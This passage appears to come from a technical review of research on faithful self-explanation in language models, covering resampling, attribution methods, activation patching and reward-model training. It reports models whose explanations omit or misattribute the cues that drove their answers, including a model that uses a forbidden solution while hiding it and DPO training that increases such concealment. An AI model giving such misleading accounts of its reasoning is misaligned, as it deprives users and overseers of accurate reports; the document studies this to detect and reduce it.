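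| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o attributed its answer to the ambiguity of the men's actions and never cited their wealth. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, it often chose the man asking for help. Matton and colleagues infer that safety training makes the model cautious when a question mentions social identity, and that its explanations hide this. The explanations omit the influence of the wealth references, and they may also contain a false attribution, since the men's actions had almost no effect on the answer.

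The correlation is less useful as a label than the numbers it is calculated from. GPT-4o scored −0.34 on this question, but GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 even though it almost never mentioned wealth, which substantially affected its answers. The high score came mostly from the other two concepts.

The estimated effect for each question also depends partly on the other questions. Fifty responses give noisy estimates, so Matton and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all 30 questions in each dataset. They assumed that concepts in the same category, such as social identity, have effects of similar size across questions. This should make the estimates more accurate overall, but it also pulls them towards each other. A question on which gender made no difference could get a positive estimate because gender mattered in other questions.

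### From detection to training

Arcuschin and colleagues built their pipeline to detect biases and recommend it for auditing. No published study appears to have trained a model on its results, so its value as training supervision can only be inferred. Its most plausible use is to supply a short list of candidate factors already known to sway a particular model on a particular task, whereas CHIVE's candidates are guesses about what mattered in each prompt. Resampling could then label individual decisions, and a judge could check whether each response acknowledges the factor.

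Training directly on the average effects would be a mistake. A model taught to write that gender affected every hiring decision would no longer omit the influence when it was real, but the statement would usually be false, because most applicants would receive the same decision if their gender were different.

A factor also can't safely be labeled non-influential just because the pipeline found no effect. At typical sample sizes, the pipeline can reliably detect only effects of about 4 to 5 points or more. In a later experiment with Gemma 3 12B, willingness to relocate raised acceptances by 2.2 to 3.1 points, while one of the gender edits raised them by 0.2 to 2.0 points. Yet the researchers had classed relocation as non-significant and gender as significant in the original runs. A training set would need evidence that a factor's effect is close to zero, which requires more data than failing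 to detect an effect. The training set should also include the influential concepts that the pipeline discards because the model disclosed them, since these could serve as examples of correct acknowledgment.

A developer may prefer to remove the influence of some factors. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that equalizes expected rewards across about 2,500 pairs of prompts with different demographic details. The researchers labelled each pair by whether those details should affect a correct response. For example, a patient's sex can matter to a diagnosis, and a model that uses it should say so. An applicant's religion should not affect a loan decision, which would still be unfair if the model admitted using it.

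## Attribution scores and internal activations as sources of labels

CREDIT, CHIVE and the pipeline for finding unverbalized biases all change a prompt and run the model again. A developer who can inspect a model's weights can instead use attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of the prompt influenced a single response. Some of these methods still need hundreds of extra runs, and different methods often give different answers.

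### How the scores work

Perturbation methods such as LIME, SHAP and ContextCite calculate their scores from input ablations, so they still need the extra runs. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) used 500 altered inputs to calculate one set of LIME scores.

Attention weights and gradients can be computed without editing the prompt. Attention weights record how strongly the model draws on each earlier word as it processes the current one, and Admoni and colleagues describe them as simple but often unreliable. A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to very small changes in the model's internal representation of a word. *TracLLM* (2025) describes scoring a whole passage by adding up the sizes of the gradients for all its tokens, and warns that the result can be very noisy.

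A tiny change is also different from a deletion. Integrated gradients, a popular refinement, adds up the gradients while the input moves gradually from an uninformative baseline *x′* to the real input *x*:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here f is the output, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real input). Suppose f is the probability of a correct birth year and each *x* measures how much of a sentence is present, from 0 to 1. The table compares the scores in two invented cases.

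| Where the birth year appears | f | Gradient | Deletion | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 1 − (1 − x)² | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two sentences | 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) | 0 each | 0 each | 0.5 each |

In the first case, the gradient is zero because the model's confidence is already at its maximum. Weakening the sentence slightly makes no difference, but deleting it would change the answer. In the second, integrated gradients splits the credit, as the Shapley value did. All the scores are calculated correctly, but only the deletion score measures whether the answer depends on that sentence being in the prompt.

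*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that with language models, a researcher also has to decide what to explain, such as the score of one word, the probability of a whole response, or its correctness. Another choice is whether to score word pieces, sentences or whole documents.

### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-one said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared two perturbation methods and four gradient methods on several models, including a small classifier that sorted news by topic. For that classifier, they took each method's 11 highest-scoring words and measured the share that two methods ranked in the same position. For most pairs of methods,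 the share was below 0.1.

Requiring two attribution methods to rank the same word in the same position is a strict test. The sentences averaged about 44 words, so random rankings would agree on a given position only about 2% of the time. Some pairs of methods agreed much better when order was ignored. For example, plain gradients and gradients multiplied by the input shared 61% of their top words. Even so, training labels based on two such methods would often name different words as the main influence.

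Admoni and colleagues found similar disagreement in language models. They had Llama models answer multiple-choice questions and write five explanations of each answer. They calculated how much each word of the prompt contributed to each explanation, then ranked the explanations by how closely these scores matched the scores for the answer.

LIME and integrated gradients picked the same explanation as the best of five about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. The researchers call this moderate agreement, but chance would produce the same figures. Two random choices from five match one time in five, and two random sets of three share 3 × 3/5 = 1.8 explanations on average, which is 60% of three. This comparison assumes that the reported 60% is the average share of explanations in common. Noise in either set of scores could account for some of the disagreement.

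Training on the scores did not resolve the disagreement. The researchers trained the models to prefer the highest-ranked explanation over the lowest-ranked one. When LIME supplied the scores, this raised the average rank correlation between the answer's word scores and the explanation's from 0.18 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset. But when they trained on integrated gradients and evaluated with LIME, the correlation barely changed. Fine-tuning Llama on only the highest-ranked explanations lowered the LIME correlation from 0.18 to 0.11.

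The target itself is also flawed, because an explanation can draw on the same words as the answer without acknowledging their influence. For example, the sentence "The professor's opinion did not affect my answer" would depend heavily on the professor's remark, so it could rank highly even if it were false.

Some disagreement may come from biases in the methods themselves. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examined whether six methods systematically favour certain words or positions, using classifiers based on BERT. Its tests included artificial sequences of periods and commas. In the cartoon prompt, a high score on the first show might reflect a method's bias towards that position rather than anything about the model.

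Some attribution methods are more accurate than others. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) analysed 60 language model failures with plain gradients and with two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output's score back through the network one layer at a time. Plain gradients spread their scores over more words. They were also less accurate, which the researchers could tell only by altering the inputs to check the scores.

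A developer also can't safely use scores from one model to label another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) deleted sentences from yes-or-no reading questions and compared the effects across pairs of models. The median agreement was 0.45, and only 0.17 for single words. A deletion changed the internal states of different models by similar amounts but often shifted their answers in different directions. An open model's gradients are therefore a poor substitute for a closed model's.

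### Training a model to name the most influential word

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, turned attribution scores into explanations and trained models to write them. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, an older model family based on Llama 2. The models classified short social-media posts as positive or negative (Sentiment140), determined whether one sentence followed from another (SNLI), and sorted news items by topic (AGNews).

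The researchers replaced each word *w* of an input *x* in turn with a placeholder reading "REDACTED" and measured how far the probability of the model's original prediction *ŷ* fell:

I(w | x) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x with w replaced)

They took the word with the largest fall and used it to write explanations in three styles. For the post "I hate waking up early", which the model labelled negative, the training targets were:

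- *Attribution*: name the word, "hate".
- *Redaction*: rewrite the post with the placeholder in place of "hate".
- *Counterfactual*: rewrite the post so that the prediction changes, as in "I love waking up early". Tulu-2 itself suggested the new word.

They trained a separate model for each style and task on about 50,000 of these examples, mixed with 10,000 examples from Tulu-2's original instruction data so the model would keep its other skills. Only the explanation counted towards the loss, so the training did not directly reward any particular prediction.

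To test an explanation, the researchers edited the input and ran the model again. For the attribution style, they replaced the named word with the placeholder, and for the other two styles they used the model's rewritten text. They counted the explanation as faithful if the prediction changed. The table gives the share of faithful explanations for the 13B model before and after training on the same task and style.

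| Style | Sentiment140 | SNLI | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.18 → 0.30 | 0.19 → 0.28 |
| Redaction | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.32 → 0.31 | 0.15 → 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | 0.30 → 0.60 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.05 → 0.42 |

The score rose in 15 of 18 comparisons across both model sizes. Models trained on correct answers to the three tasks, without explanations, improved little or became less faithful, so extra practice at the tasks doesn't account for the gains.

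The scores look low partly because redacting one word often can't change the prediction. Sentiment140 has only two labels, so if there is a single word whose redaction would flip the prediction, redacting the word with the largest effect should flip it too. Redacting the constructed targets flipped the 7B model's prediction in 34% of a sample of training cases, so 34% is roughly the highest possible score for naming one word. The model scored 12% before training and 30% afterwards, so it had learned to find most of the decisive words. The comparison with 34% is approximate because the cases differed and training had changed the model.

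The same calculation shows that in about two-thirds of the sample, no single redaction changed the prediction, yet the target still named a most important word. These labels are defensible if a fall in probability counts as influence, but the model was never trained to say that no single word was decisive. CREDIT's training examples include "RELIED ON: none" for such cases.

### Transfer to other tasks and styles

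Training in the attribution style transferred modestly to new tasks. After learning from Sentiment140, the 13B model gained 7 percentage points on SNLI and 4 on AGNews. The redaction and counterfactual styles transferred poorly. When the researchers let the model name any number of words, its attribution score on Sentiment140 rose from 0.23 to 0.44. Longer lists are more likely to flip a prediction, so the researchers also compared explanations with equal numbers of words. The improvement held in that comparison for the attribution style, but not consistently for the other two.

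Training in one style of explanation also helped with others. A 13B model trained only to name influential words on Sentiment140 became better at redacting and rewriting posts to change its own predictions. This is encouraging because ordinary models often give explanations that are inconsistent across styles. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asked models whether two database records described the same thing. For ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1, the features the models ranked as important overlapped little with those they changed to reverse the decision. Claude-4.6 was more consistent.

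Doi and colleagues considered whether their models had memorized a list of words that tend to pass the test. The model trained on Sentiment140 named words such as "hate" and "can't" for posts, but "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" for news. They take this as a sign of a more general ability. The difference is evidence against a fixed list, but anyone who knows English would also choose "Google" to explain why a news item is about technology. Their main experiments do not compare the trained model with an outside model that explains the same predictions, so it is unclear how much the model learned about itself.

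### Whether the test favours the targets

The attribution and redaction tests favour the targets because the researchers chose each word whose replacement with a placeholder had the largest effect, and the tests use the same placeholder. A target based on integrated gradients might name a word that contributes more in some other sense but does worse on these tests. The gains therefore don't show that erasure is a better source of labels than other attribution methods.

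This matters less if the label is only meant to predict what happens when someone redacts the word. But a reader who sees "hate" named as the reason will expect the prediction to change under other edits too, such as deleting the word or replacing it with a milder one. A placeholder may also be unfamiliar to the model, the problem Hase and colleagues studied in BERT.

The counterfactual test is more independent because it replaces the word with an ordinary one. The 13B model's gain on this test, from 0.30 to 0.60 on Sentiment140, suggests that it learned more than how to react to placeholders. However, changing "hate" to "love" reverses the meaning of the post. A competent model should change its prediction, so the test mostly measures whether the model knows what the words mean.

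The amount of text a test leaves in place can affect how attribution methods compare. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes comparing methods while keeping the same expected share of the input. It finds that some methods select a small amount of sufficient evidence, while others select evidence more broadly. Doi and colleagues control for the amount of text in their main tests by accepting only explanations that change one word.

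### Training models to describe their internal workings

Li and colleagues created labels for internal features, for changes to activations and for deleted parts of the input. An activation is a list of numbers that represents a token at some layer of the model. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation into a few active features from a large dictionary. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names".

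The researchers used automatically generated descriptions from the public database Neuronpedia as feature labels. They inserted features into Llama 3.1 8B as if they were words and trained the model to describe them. On features kept out of training, a judge scored the trained model's descriptions at 76 out of 100 for similarity to the Neuronpedia labels. Copying the description of the most similar training feature scored 59. The labels were noisy, and the trained model's descriptions predicted where features were active slightly better than the labels it had learned from.

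These descriptions cannot serve as influence labels. A feature for expert opinions might be active whenever a professor appears in the prompt, even if the professor's recommendation doesn't affect the answer.

*Activation patching* does test an effect. The researchers run the model on "Paris is the capital of" and again on "Rome is the capital of", and save the activations from the second run. They then repeat the first run but replace the activation at one position, such as the city's name, with the saved one. If the model now answers "Italy" instead of "France", that activation carried information that decided the answer. If the answer stays the same, patching that position and layer had no decisive effect. In symbols, the measured effect is

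d( M(x), M(x; h(x) ← h(x′)) )

where M is the model, *x* and *x′* are the two prompts, h is the activation that the researchers replace, and d measures the difference between the outputs.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether each patch would change the answer, and to what. It was completely right in 64% of cases, compared with 5% before training. They also trained it to predict the effect of deleting a hint, such as "Hint: A", from a multiple-choice question, and its score rose from 9% to 83%. Before this training, the model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, whereas in Karvonen and colleagues' hint tests, untrained Qwen3-8B predicted one almost every time. The two studies used different prompts and hints, but these opposite results are further evidence that the untrained model's predictions depend heavily on the wording of the question.

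Patching still requires extra runs, and somebody must choose the second prompt. A whole WildChat conversation has no obvious alternative the way "Paris" has "Rome". The researchers also had to choose which activations to replace. They divided the model's layers into four blocks and patched one block at a time, so testing every position in a ten-token sentence would require 40 patches. The hints in the deletion task were planted cues, so the method offers a way to teach models the results of experiments, but it does not find unplanted factors to test. Li and colleagues recommend checking a model's self-descriptions against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

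### Tools that read activations

A tool that reads a model's activations might reveal a cause without editing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with CHIVE's claims about the effects of prompt edits. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a claim, and asked it for the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, Opus could also call a tool up to five times to inspect the target model's activations. The table shows how each tool changed the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, compared with reading the conversation alone.

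| Tool | What it gives Opus | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Answers to questions about activations from a chosen stretch of text | −0.005 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | A written description of the activation at each chosen token | −0.012 |
| Sparse autoencoder | The 15 most active features at each chosen token, with descriptions | −0.005 |

All three confidence intervals included zero, so the tools made no measurable difference. The researchers looked for a benefit by varying the number of tool calls and tokens, replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and having Claude Fable 5 improve the instructions for each tool overnight. On short conversations, they also gave the predictor the natural-language autoencoder's description of every token. None of this helped, and the tools also failed on Qwen3-8B and on a model that reasoned before answering.

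Opus did use what the tools returned, but the gains and losses cancelled out. Sometimes a tool revealed a useful memorized association, and at other times it missed the relevant information or misled Opus. The tool outputs nearly always described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. A judge found that the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the claims whose edits did change the behaviour. In the randomNum example, a description could mention the name "max" and a mistaken range, both of which Opus could already see in the conversation, without stating that the name led to the mistake.

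### Hidden quirks and ordinary causes

The same kinds of tools have helped investigators find quirks that researchers trained into models. In one test, a model had learned to keep a word secret. Investigators often found the word by looking for concepts that were active just as the model began its reply but appeared nowhere in the conversation. With natural behaviour, the cause is usually a feature of the prompt, so we would expect to find it in the activations anyway. Success with implanted quirks is therefore weak evidence that a tool can label unplanted factors.

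The null result covers only tools that read activations, so it is not evidence against activation patching. Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching and other interventions because these would come close to running the experiment that Opus was supposed to predict. There may also have been little room for improvement, since nobody knows how well a perfect predictor could do without running the edits. The researchers leave open whether the causal link is missing from the activations or whether current tools fail to extract it. If current tools are the problem, training them on CHIVE's data might help.

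### Scores as a guide to experiments

Attribution scores are currently most useful for choosing which experiments to run. Suppose a user supplies a document of 98 sentences. A gradient calculation could rank the sentences by attribution score, and a program could then delete each of the top five separately and all five together. This requires six altered prompts instead of 98, with several responses to each if the answers vary. The label would come from the measured change in the answer, so an inaccurate score would waste model calls but could not by itself create a false positive.

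Labels for non-influence need more care. If a program labeled every low-scoring sentence non-influential, any influential sentence the attribution method missed would become a false negative in the training data. It should therefore also delete some low-scoring sentences, one at a time and in groups (in case several supply the same fact), and label only those it has tested.

Researchers also have to turn a score into a hypothesis before they can test it, because a high score on "Phineas and Ferb" could reflect either the show's fame or its position. Tools that read activations might suggest such hypotheses, but there is little evidence that they add anything. In the four published cases that Karvonen and colleagues examined, older Claude models, given a description of the behaviour, could often guess the causes that the natural-language autoencoder had found. Their main experiment tested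 whether tools help a predictor judge a proposed cause. To test directly whether the tools help find causes, researchers could give them to CHIVE's investigator and count how many additional causes its edits confirm.

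## How training can reward a plausible explanation over a true one

A reward model, which scores responses during training, receives the prompt, the answer and the explanation, but no evidence of how the language model would have answered a different prompt. If the prompt forbids the use of a cue and the language model uses it anyway, an explanation that leaves the cue out can score as well as one that admits using it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls a preference for plausible explanations over faithful ones "faithfulness bias". *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) tested whether training on reward model scores makes explanations less faithful.

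### Two forbidden cues

The researchers built two tasks that each contain a useful cue and an instruction not to use it. In *Math Book*, the model has to solve a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt includes a "book" of three problems with solutions to two of them, including the one the model has to solve. The instruction forbids the model to use the solutions. To measure the cue's influence, the researchers replace the solution to that problem with a solution to a different one.

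In *BiasQA*, the model chooses between "he" and "she" to complete a sentence. In one example, a dental assistant tells a patient that "he" or "she" will start the procedure soon. The model is instructed not to rely on stereotypes about professions. To remove the cue, the researchers change "dental assistant" to "person".

One Math Book problem asks how long Roy takes to finish five tablets if he takes one every 15 minutes. Without the solution in its prompt, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct multiplied 5 by 15 and answered 75 minutes. With the solution in its prompt, it correctly answered 60, explaining that Roy takes the first tablet at minute 0 and the last at minute 60. The explanation is mathematically correct, but it omits that the solution lists the same times.

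The researchers had a larger Llama model write three responses to each of 200 Math Book problems. One was wrong, one was correct, and one was correct and admitted using the solution. When the instruction not to use the solution was included, a reward model with 27 billion parameters gave correct responses lower scores on average if they admitted using it. Without the instruction, correct responses scored highly either way. It is reasonable to penalize an open violation, but the reward model could not detect a hidden one.

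### Before and after preference optimization

Ferreira and colleagues then trained Llama with direct preference optimization (DPO). For each prompt, the model wrote ten responses, and DPO trained it to prefer the one with the highest reward over the one with the lowest. They repeated this with a second, smaller reward model.

A response counted as unfaithful if it gave the cued answer (the correct option or the stereotypical pronoun) without acknowledging the cue, and the model did not give that answer when the cue was removed. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful responses. "Single" means one response made of the most probable words, and "majority" means the majority of 16 sampled responses.

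| Model | Math Book, single | Math Book, majority | BiasQA, single | BiasQA, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| After DPO, 8B reward model | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| After DPO, 27B reward model | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |

The percentage rose in six of eight comparisons. Both exceptions came from the smaller reward model on BiasQA, so the effect depends on which responses the particular reward model scores highly.

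Some of these responses may not reflect the cue, since almost any edit can change a close decision. On BiasQA, the original model's single responses used the stereotypical pronoun only about 5 points more often when the sentence named the profession, yet 13.7% counted as unfaithful. Naming the profession must therefore have switched at least 9% of the sentences away from the stereotypical pronoun. After DPO with the larger reward model, the difference was nearly 18 points. Reliance on the profession therefore grew by more than the table indicates, while the rate of acknowledgment stayed at about 26%. That rate is approximate, because the labels from the language model used to detect acknowledgments matched the researchers' labels on only 79% of a BiasQA sample (95% for Math Book).

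In a test without any training, the larger reward model chose the best of 16 responses. On Math Book, accuracy rose from 75% to 94% when the solution was present, while acknowledgments fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Accuracy also rose from 56% to 79% when the solution was missing, which suggests that the gain came largely from the reward model being good at picking correct answers rather than from hidden cheating. BiasQA gives much better evidence that the reward model favours answers based on the cue, because stereotypical answers rose from 57% to 72% with the profession and only from 49% to 52% without it.

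### Adding the missing evidence

Ferreira and colleagues' remedy is to give the reward model the result of an experiment. Let *y* be a response to the original prompt and *y′* a response to the prompt without the cue. If the two answers suggest that the cue mattered, a program adds a disclaimer to *y* before the reward model scores it. In Math Book, it reads "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." The reward model already penalizes such admissions, so it needs no further training. The researchers tried two rules:

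- *Rule D*: add the disclaimer if *y* and *y′* give different answers.
- *Rule C*: add it if *y* gives the cued answer and *y′* does not.

The table shows how each rule changed the percentage of unfaithful responses compared with ordinary DPO.

| Reward model and rule | Math Book, single | Math Book, majority | BiasQA, single | BiasQA, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, rule D | 25.7 → 24.5 | 34.0 → 33.6 | 13.2 → 8.0 | 9.8 → 2.4 |
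| 8B, rule C | 25.7 → 22.8 | 34.0 → 31.6 | 13.2 → 7.4 | 9.8 → 3.9 |
| 27B, rule D | 27.2 → 28.3 | 33.9 → 35.2 | 20.8 → 10.7 | 25.0 → 7.5 |
| 27B, rule C | 27.2 → 23.6 | 33.9 → 32.5 | 20.8 → 12.3 | 25.0 → 11.7 |

The remedy worked well on BiasQA, where every result was better than the original model's. It helped only a little on Math Book, where the majority results stayed worse than before DPO. When the larger reward model chose the best of 16 responses, rule C removed 41% of the cue's effect on Math Book accuracy and 71% of its effect on BiasQA stereotypes, compared with 9% and 32% for rule D. Adding the disclaimer to every response had little effect, so the benefit came from adding it to the right ones.

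Rule D probably does worse because it adds more disclaimers by mistake. During training and selection, each check uses only one sampled response to the prompt without the cue. If the cue has no effect on a problem that the model solves half the time, rule C would still flag a quarter of the model's responses, and rule D at least half. Drawing several responses without the cue, as CREDIT does, would reduce these errors.

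The disclaimer also discourages the model from using the cue but doesn't encourage it to be honest. A response that admits using the solution gets the same disclaimer as one that hides it, so admitting it doesn't raise the reward. This makes sense for a forbidden cue. But if a developer wants the model to say when a professor's opinion changed its answer, the reward has to favour a true acknowledgment over silence.

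Under both rules, somebody must know the cue in advance to remove it and name it in a disclaimer. Rule C also requires knowing which answer the cue favours. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a language model could search prompts for items on a list of protected attributes and rewrite them, but somebody would still have to write the list. If the list left out the order of options, the reward model would have no evidence against the explanation that the model chose *Phineas and Ferb* for its fame.

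### When the most plausible cause is usually true

Correct labels can also reward plausibility. Suppose the most plausible cause is the true one for 70 of the 100 answers in a training set. A model that always names the most plausible cause scores 70% without knowing why it gave any answer. A model with some knowledge of what caused its answers might score 75%, so the reward for acquiring that knowledge would be small.

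The solution is to use equal numbers of true and false causes that are equally plausible. Always naming the plausible cause then scores 50%. But it isn't enough for the totals to be equal, as this invented set of 200 candidate causes shows:

| | True causes | False causes |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible candidates | 70 | 30 |
| Implausible candidates | 30 | 70 |

A model that accepts every plausible cause and rejects every implausible one has a balanced accuracy of 70% on this set, even though the set has 100 true and 100 false causes. Its score would fall to 50% only if half of the plausible causes and half of the implausible ones were true.

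Zhou and colleagues removed one such shortcut by separately testing the answers that agreed with a suggestion. They also used shuffled labels to rule out gains from the format alone. For unplanted factors, a developer could ask an outside model that hasn't seen the experimental results to rate how plausible each candidate cause is, then select equal numbers of true and false candidates at each rating. The hypotheses that CHIVE's investigator tested and rejected would be a good source of plausible false causes. The main drawback is that many labels would go unused.

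### Three kinds of grader

Different graders would give very different scores to a model that always names the most plausible cause. The table continues the example in which that cause is the real one 70% of the time.

| Grader | What the model earns | What the grader can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A judge who reads the explanation | Nearly full marks | Any cause that the text hides |
| A simulator who predicts from it | A gain of 0 to 20 points | A false cause that predicts well |
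| A measured outcome | 70%, or 50% on matched cases | Any cause that nobody tested |

A judge, whether a person or a model, rewards an explanation for making sense. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* criticises MARIO on these grounds. MARIO, an earlier method, rewards an explanation if an outside judge can infer the correct answer from it. This favours a convincing argument for the answer, even if something else led the model to that answer.

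A false explanation is less likely to score well with a simulator, because it often leads to wrong predictions. Suppose a simulator predicts correctly whenever it assumes the right cause, and is right 70% of the time when it assumes the most plausible one. An explanation that names the most plausible cause adds nothing if the simulator already expects that cause, but it improves a weaker simulator that would otherwise guess at random from 50% to 70%. Comparing the result with a simulator that sees only the answer, as Hase and Potts do, corrects for what the answer reveals but not for the simulator's failure to infer the plausible cause without help.

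A false cause can also predict well if it usually occurs with the true one. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which proposes scoring explanations by how well they help a simulator, gives the example of a model that claims to refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". If the model actually refuses because of violent intent, this rule still predicts its refusals accurately as long as the test prompts express violent intent with that word. Only a violent prompt without the word, or a harmless prompt with it, would expose the mistake.

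A measured outcome doesn't depend on how convincing the explanation is, but a correct measurement can still make a poor label if the researcher tests a badly chosen influence. If a researcher deletes *Phineas and Ferb* from the list, the model will stop choosing it. The label would record that the show's presence influenced the answer, and training would reward the model for writing that it chose the show because it was on the list. That statement is true but useless, because the deletion doesn't test whether the show's fame or its position in the list influenced the choice.

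The edit can also measure the wrong thing. In *Why2Speak* (2026), researchers rewarded a model when its decisions depended on its written reasoning, which they measured by altering that reasoning. The alterations affected decisions mostly by disrupting the format, so a model could earn the reward by needing some reasoning text to be present, whatever it said. Training with this reward did not make the reasoning more faithful, or even increase the dependence it targeted. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that training towards one test of faithfulness did not consistently improve results on others. For example, training on a test that inserts mistakes into the reasoning did not reliably help on one that makes the model answer early.

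Even a good experiment shows only whether a factor had influence. A judge still has to read the explanation and decide whether it acknowledges that factor, so a reward based on measured outcomes keeps some of the judge's weaknesses.

### Plausible explanations can be informative

A developer might reply that plausible explanations deserve a reward because they often help people predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, provide good evidence that they do. They gave 18 models descriptions of people and asked for a prediction, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon resign. They then described a similar case, which in most of the datasets was a real record that differed in at most two features. Five other models predicted the first model's answer to the second case, with and without its explanation of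 the first. The normalized simulatability gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the predictors' accuracy was 64% to 75% without explanations and 70% to 82% with them, depending on which model they were predicting. The normalized gain ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped on average.

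This result fits the 70% example, in which naming the plausible cause helps a predictor that would not have thought of it. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a different family's model that had given the same answer. Averaged by family, these replacements produced gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations, so they provided about 90% of the benefit. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which Mayne and colleagues interpret as self-knowledge.

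Better predictors also benefited less from the explanations. The normalized gain, calculated from the reported accuracies, was 33% to 36% for the three weaker predictors and 23% to 24% for the two stronger ones. Part of the benefit came from reducing a bias toward expecting the model's answer to change. When the answer stayed the same, predictors wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and 12% to 20% with it. An explanation could reduce this bias just by making the original answer sound firm.

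The gains were smallest on ethical questions. They averaged 6% on dilemmas about self-driving cars, compared with 43% on diabetes, and explanations by Gemma 3 12B made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to have a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Although the principle is a respectable reason, it did not predict the second choice, and the pedestrians' gender would have.

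Concealment probably doesn't explain most of the failures, though. When models predicted incomes, their explanations were no more likely to mislead if the second person differed in race, sex or age, but about 1.4 or 1.6 times as likely to mislead if education differed (the paper gives both figures). Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant information. Their prompts did not forbid using any of that information, whereas Ferreira and colleagues deliberately gave the model a reason to hide the cue.

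Mayne and colleagues classify 5% to 15% of explanations as highly misleading because all five predictors were wrong after reading them. This may overstate the harm, since the definition doesn't require any predictor to have been right without the explanation. But their test also misses some errors. It uses real records, which keeps the cases realistic, but two features can change at once, so an explanation that names the wrong one may still lead to a correct prediction.

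The tasks are also much simpler than ordinary conversations, with a short list of features and only two possible answers. Karvonen and colleagues, whose trained explanations misled strong simulators, suggest that this difference in tasks may explain the conflicting results. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) extends the approach to human users, and Mayne and colleagues cite its findings as positive too. Mayne and colleagues caution that their own measure describes average performance when models have no clear incentive to mislead, and that it may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

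They also suggest using the gain as a training reward. To avoid paying a model for what any reader could have guessed, a developer could compare its explanation with an outsider's:

reward = accuracy with the model's own explanation − accuracy with an outside model's explanation

In Mayne and colleagues' experiments, this difference in accuracy would be only between about half a percentage point and just over one point, so training on it would require many examples and strong predictors.

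## Noise and cost of the labels compared

Labels based on a measured outcome are less easily distorted by a misleading explanation than labels from a judge who reads only the explanation, but they can still be wrong by chance when the model samples its words. Drawing more responses makes such errors rarer but takes more compute. CHIVE draws 10 or 30 responses to each version of a prompt, CREDIT draws four answers without the supplied information, and the word-insertion method in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* compares only two answers.

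### Chance errors in resampling

Suppose that a behaviour occurs with probability *p* before an edit and *p′* after it, and that a researcher draws *n* responses to each prompt. The standard error of the measured change is

√[(p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)) / n]

If the behaviour occurs half the time and the edit does nothing, the standard deviation of the measured difference is 22 percentage points with ten responses per condition and 13 with thirty. The table applies CHIVE's thresholds (at least 50 points for a true claim, at most 15 for a false one) to three invented edits. The percentages are calculated from the binomial distribution, not measured, and some rows don't add to 100 because of rounding.

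| Rate before and after the edit | Responses per prompt | Labelled true | Labelled false | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 10 | 4% | 50% | 46% |
| 50% and 50% | 30 | below 0.1% | 75% | 25% |
| 70% and 30% | 10 | 42% | 11% | 48% |
| 70% and 30% | 30 | 24% | 2% | 74% |
| 80% and 20% | 10 | 80% | 1% | 19% |
| 80% and 20% | 30 | 87% | below 0.1% | 13% |

An error rate of 4% can make a large share of the "influential" labels false when few of the tested candidates matter. Suppose one candidate in ten matters and the test catches 90% of the real effects. Out of 1,000 candidates, it finds 90 of the 100 real influences and wrongly flags 36 of the other 900, so nearly three in ten of the 126 "influential" labels are false. At an error rate of 0.1%, the share would be about one in a hundred.

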